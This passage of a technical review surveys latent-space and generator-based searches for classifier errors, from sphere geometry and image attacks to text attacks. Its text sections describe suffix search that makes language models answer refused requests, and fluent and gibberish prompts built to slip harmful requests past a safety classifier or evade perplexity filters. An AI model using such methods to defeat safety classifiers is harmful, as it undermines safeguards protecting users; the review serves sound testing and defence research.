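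The mathematics predicts this combination of perfect test results and nearby errors. Gilmer and colleagues prove a version of the isoperimetric bound for spheres, in which the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n for an error rate p in n dimensions. At one error in ten million, the maximum is roughly 0.23. They also trained 60 networks, using three designs and different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the maximum. The problem seemed to disappear below 100 dimensions, where their search no longer found errors by the end of training.

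A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It squares the coordinates of a point (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and compares the sum with 1. The network is perfectly accurate only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, well over half of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the wrong coefficients average out. A point on the inner sphere that puts all its length on one coordinate with a coefficient above 1 is misclassified. It lies exactly on the manifold, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

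### How far real images follow this geometry

Later work disputed whether the same geometry explains why real image classifiers are fragile, and Gilmer and colleagues had already found reasons to doubt it. Using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them in pixel space. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A network that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated distance of 5.0. It was therefore more robust even though it made no fewer ordinary errors. The theorem for spheres rules out such an improvement for a network already close to the bound.

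A classifier need not fail on the sphere task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for it, based on the distances between points. One of the networks Gilmer and colleagues tested also reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. Their theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors.

Other researchers measured whether real images have concentration of measure, the property that the result depends on. In a distribution with this property, any set with more than a negligible probability lies close to almost every point. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how robust a classifier with a given error rate could be on standard image collections, and found that the best trained models fell far short of that limit. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm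 Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for half-spaces of pixel space that hold about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and have few other images nearby. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range, only 6.3% of images could reach the best half-space, compared with 18.1% under the earlier method.

A 5% error rate therefore does not imply that most photographs are within a faint pixel change of an error. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of image classifiers' fragility. They claim only that the data do not rule out a network learning the half-space they found.

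*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) reaches a compatible conclusion by theory. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is "concentrated", used here in a different sense to mean that nearly all its data occupy a tiny volume of the input space. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no general method for finding it. The two spheres meet these conditions because they have no volume and are separated by a gap of 0.3.

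These objections concern distances between images. They do not affect the latent-space argument, because a generator's latent variables follow a normal distribution by design. We can therefore expect a search through the latent space to find nearby errors even where faint pixel changes would not reach them. However, two images separated by a short latent step may look quite different.

### Gaps between the pieces of the manifold

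The generator introduces its own errors when the real data form separate pieces. A continuous generator maps nearby latent points to nearby images, and a path can join any two points in a normal latent space. If one point produces a 3 and the other a 7, the images along the path change gradually from one digit to the other. Unless all of these images are plausible digits, some of the generator's output lies off the data manifold.

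*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) uses the isoperimetric inequality to calculate the minimum share of a generator's output that falls in the gaps between separate pieces of the data. Suppose the data form two equally common pieces a distance D apart, and the generator covers both equally and has Lipschitz constant L. Latent points that produce different pieces must be at least D/L apart, and the region between them has a minimum probability. If D/L is 0.1, at least 4% of the generator's output falls in the gap. If D/L is 1, more than a third does. If D/L and the share of the data covered stay fixed, the proportion of output that lands on the data falls towards zero as the number of pieces increases.

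A generator can produce fewer items in the gaps between pieces of the data by leaving out some of the pieces. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes this as a trade-off with covering all the data. Either choice weakens a safety test. A generator that omits a rare category of harm can't reveal failures in that category, while one that covers everything gives the search many items that belong to none of the pieces.

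The search may well reach off-data images first. If 4% of latent points produce such images, at least half of all latent points lie within 1.75 units of one that does. For errors that occur once in a million draws, the corresponding distance is 4.75 units. A classifier may respond unpredictably to images unlike any in its training data, so a program that doesn't check whether images are valid could fill its list of failures with off-data images.

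One remedy is to divide the latent space as well. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove that a continuous generator must give too much density to some off-data point if its latent distribution mixes fewer normal distributions than the data have pieces. Using simple two-dimensional shapes, they compared generators with one latent component per class to generators with one fewer. They moved points slightly off the shapes and used each generator to project them back. The average projection error was less than a third as large with one component per class. Dividing the latent space works when the pieces match known classes, but harmful content may have subdivisions that nobody has labelled. Tanielian and colleagues instead discard latent points where a small step changes the output sharply, since such points often map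 to gaps between the pieces.

### What carries over to text

The isoperimetric inequality itself applies to text if a decoder turns a vector of normally distributed latent numbers into a sentence. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their bound on latent distance does not require the decoder to be smooth. If one in a million random latent draws decodes to a sentence that the classifier gets wrong, at least half of all latent points lie within 4.75 units of an error.

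The argument fails at the step from latent distance to similarity. Wang's experiments showed that a small latent step in the right direction can replace half or more of the tokens in a decoded text. Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps in the generator's output, but their bound on the output distance is then at least as large as the biggest jump. If a decoder can replace most of a sentence at once, the bound guarantees little more than that the classifier gives some other sentence a different answer.

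Most language models choose one token at a time, using a fresh random number for each choice, rather than generating a whole text from a single latent vector. One could treat these random numbers as the latent vector, and the inequality would apply to them. But changing the number used to choose the third token can alter every token that follows, so a short distance between two vectors would be almost no evidence that their texts are similar.

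Counting changed tokens is a more natural measure, and McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar bound for it. If the n tokens of a text were independent, reaching an error would take at most √(n · ln(1/p)/2) token changes on average. For an error rate p of one in a million, this is 83 tokens for a text of 1,000 but about 12 for a prompt of 20, which is more than half of it. The tokens of real text are also far from independent.

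The result about gaps does not directly apply to text either. A text decoder's output jumps from one sentence to another, so it could in principle jump straight between two sensible sentences. Whether it does so or produces nonsense in between depends on how it was trained.

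## Image experiments with known and learned manifolds

Gilmer and colleagues could describe the manifold of their two concentric spheres exactly, but nobody can look at a point in 500 dimensions and judge whether an error there is natural. People can easily judge photographs, but nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies. Two groups of researchers avoided both problems by drawing simple pictures with a program. The program's settings are the true latent variables, and every picture it can draw lies on the manifold.

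### Letters in a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They made 112 versions of each letter in each font by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image varies smoothly with the settings for these transformations, so a gradient search can work back through the classifier and the drawing program to the settings. The search changed the settings but not the letter, so the true label stayed the same.

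For comparison, they ran an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured how far each altered image was from the manifold by searching for the settings that reproduced it most closely. The closest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the altered image was about as far from the manifold as it was from the original. The attack had therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold.

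Stutz and colleagues attribute this to training, which makes the loss low and nearly constant along the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in directions that lead away from it. An attack that follows the gradient takes those directions even if there are also errors on the manifold, which did exist but were much harder to find. On handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, for which the team had to train generators, the latent search made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

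The team then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. Classifiers trained on more images made fewer errors on test images, and latent attacks on them succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. The link between test error and the success rate of latent attacks was clear for FONTS and the handwritten characters but weaker for clothing, where the generator's images were less like real errors. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data.

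This is good evidence that latent attacks can help to rank classifiers. A classifier that they fool less often than another probably makes fewer ordinary mistakes too. It is weaker evidence about the individual images found, because the search selects images for difficulty, regardless of how likely they are. This matters less than usual in FONTS, because the program draws each setting uniformly from a fixed range, so no permitted slant or angle is rarer than another, which isn't guaranteed for photographs.

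At each training step, Stutz and colleagues also used the search to look for latent changes that raised the classifier's loss, and trained it on the resulting images. On FONTS this reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. With learned generators, the benefit was smaller for handwritten characters and nearly disappeared for clothing. Searching over shifts, rotations and similar changes instead of a generator's latent space restored the benefit on both, and worked better than applying such changes at random.

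These results depended on using a separate generator for each class. When the team trained one generator on all classes, the search often turned one character into another, even with a much smaller limit on the latent change. Training on these images gave slightly higher test error than ordinary training, because some of the labels were wrong. A single generator covering both harmful and harmless images could cause the same problem for a safety classifier.

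### Curves that may cross themselves

FONTS has no boundary between classes, since no sequence of shifts and rotations turns an A into a B. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task with such a boundary. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from 1,200 latent numbers and computes the true label from its geometry. It can therefore recompute the label after any latent change, which is impossible with photographs.

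A network trained on 66 million of these images correctly classified 98.75% of new ones. Kindermans and Staats searched the latent space at nine different radii, and the most effective search reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. A pixel attack that was very hard to see reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

Increasing the latent radius beyond 0.075 did not help the attack. Larger steps changed the true label more often and could produce a curve that was easier to classify than the original.

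Kindermans and Staats call the remaining errors "excusable" because the images are difficult. They measured difficulty by how far a curve's latent numbers had to move to reach the boundary where the true answer changes. About 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 units of this boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without an attack. The errors found by latent search were typically further from the boundary than these mistakes, but closer to it than most curves. Many of them also look ambiguous to a person.

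However, errors were often closer than the attack's low success rate suggests. The latent numbers have known distributions, so the isoperimetric inequality applies with a small adjustment. For an error rate of 1.25%, it implies that at least 37% of curves have an error within 4.8 units, the largest radius tested. Yet the network was at least 94.8% accurate against the attack at that radius. The attack searched for a high loss without checking the true label along the way, so it could pass an error and end up among curves where the network's new answer was correct.

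Training on about 33,000 images instead of 66 million lowered accuracy on new curves to 89.35%. Kindermans and Staats point out that photograph datasets are much smaller than theirs and often contain images with more than one reasonable label. Their results show that a classifier can have few inexcusable errors on the manifold, but they don't show that ordinary image classifiers do.

### Attacks through learned generators

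Latent attacks on ordinary image collections have been far more successful. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran gradient searches through class-conditional generators. The attacks reduced accuracy from 98.82% to 10.74% for a digit classifier, from 91.80% to 3.41% on CIFAR-10, and from 74.72% to 0.26% on ImageNet.

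These classifiers may have had too little training data and really do make many errors on the manifold. Or the generators may have produced images that were unrealistic or belonged to the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues chose the search radius by looking at image quality and relied on the generators to preserve the labels, so we can't tell from these accuracy figures which explanation is right.

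They also tried a method that needs no generator. For each class in CIFAR-10, they calculated the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most, and restricted the attack to those directions. With 500 directions, a classifier's accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12%. With the 500 directions of least variation, it fell to 22%. The attack can therefore easily cause errors by moving in directions in which real images vary. But 500 is many more than the few dozen dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet photographs, so most combinations of these directions probably don't produce an image a camera would record.

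### People as judges

Researchers have usually asked people to judge what a generator has drawn. Zhao and colleagues did so in 2017, in the pilot study of their outward search. Because that search always ends in an error, they compared classifiers by the distance to the error instead of by success rate. On 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 latent units for a simple classifier with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71%. Distances were also larger for more accurate classifiers across a set of 80 digit classifiers. Part of this pattern follows from geometry. If the generator reproduces the data well, the isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance to about 1.3 units at the simple classifier's error rate and 2.2 at the neural network's.

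Participants in the pilot study thought that 88% of the images that fooled the simple classifier looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those that fooled the neural network. They also judged the images that fooled the simple classifier to be closer to the originals 87% of the time. The search had to go further to fool the neural network, which was the better classifier, and the images became less natural. A tester can expect the same difficulty with a good safety classifier.

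Song and colleagues, in their 2018 work on images, used a class-conditional generator G and a second classifier c to keep the label fixed. To find a 3 that the target classifier f reads as an 8, their search minimises

−log f(8 | G(z, 3)) + λ₁ · D(z) − λ₂ · log c(3 | G(z, 3)).

Here f(8 | G(z, 3)) is the target's confidence that the image is an 8, and c(3 | G(z, 3)) is the second classifier's confidence that it is a 3. D(z) is how far, on average, the latent numbers move beyond a small permitted distance from their random starting values. Without this term, the search might return the same image every time. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

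Five online workers labelled each resulting image, and the majority vote counted as its true label. Workers could also answer that the image showed no legitimate digit. The procedure was reliable on real digits, where the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time.

The targets included two digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool one of them on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues report success rates of 88.8% against this classifier and 86.6% against the other. The rates were between 84% and 91% against classifiers of digits, house numbers and faces that had been trained to resist pixel attacks.

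In the tests on the two guaranteed classifiers, Song and colleagues collected only images that the classifier got wrong, then measured what share of them workers judged to show the requested digit. The 88.8% success rate therefore measures how reliably the generator draws the requested digit at the points where the search ends, not how often the classifier fails.

The failures were also fairly specific to the classifier under attack. The team tested five other networks on the images with confirmed labels that the first had misclassified, and they classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. If these digits had been hard for any classifier to read, the other networks would have made more mistakes.

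### Wrong labels and unrealistic images

If the classifier's label for an image differs from the generator's, either could be wrong. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be wrong, but their argument relies on strong assumptions. If a generator draws the wrong digit in one of every 100 images, a classifier misreads one in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the generator causes about ten of every 11 mismatches. With a more accurate classifier, the generator would cause an even larger share of these supposed failures.

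Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured how often this happens by asking people to label digits that a classifier with guarantees against small pixel changes had apparently misread. When the digits came from an ordinary generator, without any search, people saw the intended digit in only 66% of them, so about a third of the apparent errors arose because the generator had failed to draw the intended digit.

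Their own method retrains the generator instead of searching its latent space. They start with a generator that already produces realistic images, then train it to produce images that are both realistic and misclassified. These aims conflict. When they trained a generator for both from scratch, the changes that made its images more realistic were almost exactly opposite to those that made them fool the classifier. Starting with a trained generator reduced the conflict, and 80% of the resulting images kept the intended label.

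To test realism, Dunn and colleagues showed people ten images and asked which was most likely to be generated. People missed the generated image 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected from guessing. The figures were better against an ordinary classifier without guarantees, where 90% of images kept their label and people missed 60% of them. As in the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, the classifier that was harder to fool led to worse images.

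Another test paired each generated image with a real one. People preferred the generated image 24% of the time, compared with about 22% for the latent search of Song and colleagues. Indistinguishable images would have scored 50%. An ordinary pixel attack with enough noise to match the latent search's success rate did worse, and people identified its images 87.6% or 92.9% of the time, depending on the classifier. The generated digits were more realistic than the noisy ones, although people could usually tell something was wrong.

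In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier human studies, including the one by Song and colleagues, as statistically inadequate. Researchers running such studies often did not calculate how many participants they needed or check whether participants were paying attention. Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 participants and tested their colour vision and understanding of the task. The participants rated images from six attacks, three that changed colours and three that used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

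Their standard is sensible in that they compare altered images with others from the same collection, not with an ideal photograph, so an image can be grainy or badly lit and still pass. However, a picture that looks edited may still belong to a safety classifier's deployment distribution, because people often upload edited and computer-generated pictures to image services. For such a classifier, checking whether the picture is still harmful and whether users send pictures like it is more important than checking whether it looks unmodified.

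### Traffic signs

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues used latent search to test classifiers of German traffic signs, a component of self-driving cars. They trained a conditional autoencoder on about 39,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Its decoder receives the type of sign separately, leaving 16 latent numbers to describe characteristics such as brightness, blur and size.

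The program picks a random latent vector and a type of sign, then takes 20 gradient steps to make the classifier's answer worse. Each latent number may move by at most 0.5. The program produced 86,000 images in about seven minutes, and the classifier got 76% of them wrong. Without the gradient steps, its error rate was 7.8%. A more accurate classifier had an error rate of 44% with the gradient steps and 1.7% without them.

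The error rates without search are roughly comparable to those on real test photographs, which were about 11% for the first classifier and 1% for the second. But they depend on how far from the centre of the latent space the program picks its starting points. The following results are for the first classifier, with each latent number drawn uniformly between plus and minus the limit shown.

| Limit on each starting number | Errors without search | Errors after search |
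|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 33% | 89% |

With the same classifier and decoder, the error rate under random sampling can therefore be anything from zero to a third, depending on the range sampled. We can't infer from these rates how often a car would misread a sign, because nobody has shown that any of the ranges matches what cars see on the road. Speth and colleagues also acknowledge that vectors far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images. They count an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the type of sign requested, even if the decoder drew the sign badly.

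The differences between signs may be more useful, because a developer could use them to decide which photographs to collect next. The classifier got 1,997 of 2,000 images of the "bicycles crossing" sign wrong, but fewer than 3% of those of the "no entry" sign. It tended to do worse on signs with few training photographs, although "no entry" and "stop" may also be easier because of their distinctive designs.

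Speth and colleagues also tested whether the search could find a fault they had created. They gave wrong labels to training photographs with bright surroundings, trained classifiers on them, and searched for errors in the usual way. The search had a modest effect on individual images. For one type of sign and the most heavily altered classifier, it increased the number with bright surroundings from about 1,000 of 2,000 random images to about 1,200.

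Grouping the errors by their latent vectors gave a clearer result. The researchers had mislabelled 10% of the training photographs for one classifier. One group of 385 of its errors was close to the average latent vector of images with bright surroundings, and the image at the group's centre had a bright background. No group of the original classifier's errors was as close. Real photographs can also have bright surroundings, so the search pointed to an error that the classifier would also make on real images.

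This check works only for faults that the autoencoder can represent, so it would probably miss a problem with snow-covered signs if the training photographs contained none. The method also failed on the CIFAR-100 image dataset because the autoencoder's images were too blurry to use.

### Diffusion models and naturally occurring errors

Diffusion models produce much sharper images than these autoencoders. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, describes a common method introduced by DiffAttack. The method runs the generation process backwards to find a noisy latent version of a photograph, then changes this version so that the classifier gets the image wrong after the model removes the noise. Extra terms in the loss keep the image's layout close to the original.

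A better generator does not guarantee realistic results. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compared several attacks with unaltered images in a small study of eight participants. Participants judged 91.5% of the unaltered images to be original, but only 57.0% of those from DiffAttack. The paper's own latent attack was much better at fooling classifiers, but participants judged only 19.0% of its images to be original, about the same as the 19.2% for an attack that changed pixels directly.

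Collins, French and colleagues (2025) explain in *NatADiff* how an attack that uses a diffusion model can still produce pixel noise. The model pulls the image towards natural images, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest error. That error is often a natural image with a faint layer of noise, so the process ends there. When they generated images with and without the classifier's gradient, the images were almost identical. An attack of this type may therefore find the same failures as the fast gradient sign method, even with a modern generator.

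To avoid this, Collins and colleagues average the classifier's response over transformed copies of the image, such as rotated or cropped ones. Faint noise is sensitive to such changes, so it has less influence on the average. They also steer the model towards images with features of both the true class and the wrong one. They base this on ordinary errors: a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea, for example, may not recognise a shark on sand.

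They then used the Fréchet inception distance to compare the generated images with real images that classifiers get wrong. This measure uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then compares their averages and spread between the two sets. By this measure, the generated images were closer to the real errors than images from an attack guided by the classifier's gradient alone. The generated images also fooled other classifiers much more often, as real errors tend to do.

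Fooling several classifiers does not show that an image is natural, since pixel attacks can do it too. The comparison with real errors is therefore the more important result. But it compares whole sets of images, so it can't confirm that any particular image is realistic or correctly labelled. An image with features of two classes may also have two reasonable labels. An operator could make the same comparison using harmful images that its filter had missed in use, though the distance between the sets would not show how often the filter misses such images.

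## Text experiments: suffix search compared with fluent prompts

Token-level suffix attacks add gibberish to a prompt, which is the text equivalent of pixel noise. Other searches reword the prompt and try to keep it readable, so they are closer to searching a generator's latent space. Much of the evidence about both methods comes from attacks on language models, so it applies to safety classifiers only by analogy.

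### Suffix search

The best-known suffix search dates from 2023, when Zou and colleagues used it to make language models answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. Let x be the request and y* a response that the attacker wants, such as the first words of a helpful answer. The search looks for a suffix s that makes this response as likely as possible:

maximise log P(y* | x, s) over suffixes s of a fixed length.

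When the target is a safety classifier, the search instead minimises the harm score of the prompt and suffix together.

Neither objective rewards readable text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens, and only a tiny share of them are sentences. The search therefore nearly always produces a jumble of word fragments and symbols.

Suffix search can be effective against a safety classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) attacked an 86-million-parameter classifier, a DeBERTa language model fine-tuned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Leong used the search to add 20 tokens to each of 100 prompts, and 49 then scored below the classifier's threshold of 0.5. Two of the 49 had scored below it without a suffix, so the search produced 47 new false negatives.

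One advantage of a suffix for testers is that it leaves the original request unchanged, so a harmful prompt almost certainly remains harmful. A fluent rewrite changes the wording, so someone has to check that the meaning is the same.

### Rewording exam questions

*SECA* describes a search for rewordings that make a language model hallucinate, which here means giving a wrong answer and supporting it with false or irrelevant reasons. The experiment compared fluent rewrites with suffix search on the same questions, but it did not test safety classifiers.

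The search starts with a multiple-choice question and the wrong answer to which the target model assigns the highest probability. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, generates several rewrites of the question. The program keeps those that make the wrong answer more likely than any earlier version. A stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, checks whether these keep the original meaning. The best rewrites that pass become the starting points for the next round. An acceptable rewrite of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" would be "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

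To pass, a rewrite must meet five conditions. The original and the rewrite must imply each other, and the rewrite must add no information, omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. To make the check easier, the program gives the checking model the correct answer to the original question. It does not check coherence separately, on the assumption that a language model writes coherently when instructed to.

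The targets were five open models from the Llama and Qwen families and two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano. The 347 questions came from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. On every question, all seven models gave the correct answer the highest probability. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 trials produced a wrong answer with a hallucinated explanation. Three of the open models were also attacked with suffix search.

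| Target model | Original questions | Fluent rewrites | Suffix search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

On the other four models, the original questions caused hallucinations less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and rewriting them usually raised that rate by at least 20 percentage points. The increases were smaller in subjects that mainly test recall, such as law.

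Because these rates cover 30 trials, they are much higher than the chance of a hallucination in a single trial. If every question were equally likely to fail and the trials were independent, Llama-3-3B's rates of 48.2% and 80.3% would correspond to about 2% and 5% per trial.

Suffix search did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. According to *SECA*, adding the initial gibberish made the chosen wrong answer so much less likely that the search never brought its likelihood back to the original level. This is evidence that suffix search suits the task badly, but it is weak evidence about gibberish in general, since Leong's suffixes fooled a safety classifier on nearly half of the prompts.

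The successful rewrites were usually longer than the original questions and used more varied words, and they may have obscured the questions' meaning. Real users do ask long-winded questions, so this kind of failure is easier to imagine in practice than one caused by a string of symbols. But the search kept only the most damaging wording it found, and such wording may be much rarer than long-winded questions.

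All six SECA researchers also worked on *REALISTA*, the latent search over combinations of rewrites. Like SECA, it elicits hallucinations and does not test safety classifiers. On open models, it matched or outperformed earlier attacks that use realistic prompts. It also caused hallucinations in large reasoning models that answered in their own words, where the earlier attacks failed.

SECA uses a model to check that the finished prompt has an equivalent meaning to the original, while REALISTA relies on the validity of the rewrites that go into its mixture. A mixture of valid rewrites may not be valid, so a tester would want to check the final text as well.

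### How often the meaning changes

By the automatic measure in *SECA*, none of the fluent rewrites changed the meaning of the question, while suffix search changed it in 96% to 98% of cases. Both figures overstate the difference between the two methods.

The zero follows from the design, because the model that counted the errors was the same one that had filtered the rewrites. 

Two people with science or engineering backgrounds also judged a sample of question pairs. The checking model accepted every pair that either person accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. The share they judged valid is similar to the 67% that Zinkovich and colleagues reached with their more detailed instruction.

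On a pessimistic estimate, if the successful rewrites were invalid at these same two rates, the success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B would fall from 36.9% to between about 25% and 29%, still more than double the rate for the original questions. On Llama-3-8B it would fall from 81.2% to between about 55% and 63%, and the gain over the original questions would disappear. The true loss may be smaller, because some questions with an invalid rewrite would also have failed in their original wording. It could also be larger, because a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to change the answer, and the search selects rewrites that change the answer.

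The high error rate for suffix search is partly due to the definition. A gibberish suffix breaks one of the five conditions because it adds material to the question, but readers can ignore it and still understand the question. For a safety classifier, the correct label depends on whether the prompt is still harmful, and a meaningless suffix rarely changes that.

Checking fluent rewrites of harmful prompts is harder than checking exam questions, because there is no answer key. The checker has to decide whether the rewritten request breaks the policy, which is the same judgement the safety classifier has to make. The checker can be a person or a slower, more capable model.

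The model that paraphrases the prompts can also introduce errors. Leong had GPT-4o paraphrase harmful prompts to see how safety classifiers' scores would shift, but a manual review found that about 14% to 20% of the paraphrases were GPT-4o's refusals to help. A classifier that passes such a refusal is correct, but an automatic count would record a false negative. In another set, Leong placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the program then cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 items.

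### Fluent attacks on a safety classifier

Leong also tried to fool the DeBERTa classifier with fluent prompts. GPT-5.1 rewrote each of 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times, using the classifier's score as feedback. Only one prompt ended below the threshold, with a score of 0.47. Attacks based on known jailbreak templates succeeded 1% of the time.

This is the opposite of the result in the exam-question experiment, where fluent rewrites did far better than suffixes. The classifier may be sensitive to strange tokens but good at recognising a harmful request that has been reworded. Its training data included many jailbreak prompts, which would help against templates in particular.

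The fluent search was also small. Leong planned 100 prompts with 100 rounds each but ran about 6% of that. With one success in 30, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. GPT-4o-mini gave the successful prompt the maximum harm score, but even that success is uncertain because Leong did not run the planned check on whether the rewrites kept their meaning.

The same classifier made many errors on ordinary text without any attack. Leong assembled a mixture of harmless traffic, and the classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts in it above the threshold. A search for harmful prompts that the classifier passes cannot find these false positives, however fluent its prompts are. To find both kinds of error, an operator also needs to search for harmless prompts that the classifier flags.

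### Replacing random tokens with a diffusion language model

The effect of fluency is hard to isolate when two attacks also use different search methods. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* by changing the generator and keeping the search method the same. They tested whether prompts could make language models produce excessively long outputs. In their main experiment, a prompt counted as a hit if the response reached 20,000 tokens. The prompts need not ask for anything harmful, since the risk is wasted computation.

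The experiments started with two existing attacks. RareTrap uses subset simulation to sample prompts that cause increasingly long responses, and ThinkTrap uses CMA-ES to search for the prompt that causes the longest response. Both draw a vector of normally distributed numbers and multiply it by a fixed random matrix to get a point for each position in the prompt. They then replace each point with the nearest token. Because this mapping chooses each token without regard to its neighbours, it produces gibberish.

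Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced the random mapping with Cola-DLM, a diffusion language model that turns random noise into text. With its settings fixed, the same noise always produces the same prompt, so both attacks could use the noise as their latent vector. The number of latent dimensions rose from 200 to 752 in RareTrap and from 20 to 240 in ThinkTrap.

The searches still worked. RareTrap found hits for nine of ten language models, and the longest response from each of ThinkTrap's three targets was at least as long as under the random mapping. The change also altered the estimated probability of an overlong response, by more than a factor of ten for some models.

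The prompts became far more predictable. Al-Lawati and colleagues measured perplexity per character, which divides the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens. Depending on the target, the typical value for hits fell from 3,000–6.8 million to 3.2–4.9 in RareTrap, and from 20–28 to 4.3–5.4 in ThinkTrap. ThinkTrap's gibberish was less extreme to begin with because its random mapping mostly chooses common word fragments, whereas RareTrap's chooses rare characters from several scripts.

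They then tested whether a perplexity filter could catch RareTrap's hits. They set its threshold to flag about 1% or 5% of 735 real prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. They also ran all the prompts through two guard models. Llama Guard 3 screens for harmful content, and a ProtectAI classifier looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted to hijack a model.

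| | Real prompts | Random mapping | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 735 | 805 | 293 |
| Perplexity per character | 1.9 | 38,000 | 3.6 |
| Flagged by filter, 1% setting | 1.1% | 100% | 67.9% |
| Flagged by filter, 5% setting | 5.0% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 3.4% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Flagged by ProtectAI's classifier | 0.5% | 32.3% | 9.6% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter flagged every random-mapping prompt and 68% of the fluent ones. The remaining 32% would be hard to separate from real prompts by perplexity alone. A looser threshold catches most of them but raises the false-positive rate to 5%.

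The gap between 1.9 and 3.6 compounds with every character. A fluent prompt is about 200 characters long, and at that length it is roughly 10⁵⁵ times less probable than a typical real prompt, which is why a simple filter can still catch most of the fluent prompts.

These filter results do not carry over directly to suffix attacks, because the random mapping produces prompts that are gibberish throughout, while a suffix follows a readable request. A filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt would give a lower value if the request is long and the suffix short. The gibberish was still easy to detect by perplexity in the exam-question experiment, where *SECA* measured perplexity per token with GPT-2 and set a limit of 60. Prompts from suffix search exceeded this limit by an average of 308 to 1,255, the original questions by about 1, and the fluent rewrites by at most about 1.

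Neither attack tried to fool a guard model, so the guard-model results are a side effect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 16.4% of the fluent prompts, nearly five times the rate for real prompts, although Al-Lawati and colleagues describe them as benign in content. Odd text may therefore cause false positives even when nobody is searching for them. An operator could not use the 16.4% to predict how often the guard model flags ordinary users.

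### Low perplexity and realism

The diffusion model's prompts are readable only compared with the random ones. One mentions taking "parted money to the Pitavumium", a word that does not exist. Others break off mid-sentence or consist mostly of near-identical web addresses. One of them repeats a phrase about a "Table" and "Archives" several times, and repetition lowers perplexity because a language model can predict the next copy from the previous one.

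Perplexity also depends on the unit of measurement. Al-Lawati and colleagues compared per-token perplexity on six targets. The fluent hits had medians between 95 and 286 on those targets, while the random-mapping hits had medians between 40 and 65 on five of them. By this measure, strings of unrelated Korean, Arabic and Chinese characters would count as more natural than broken English.

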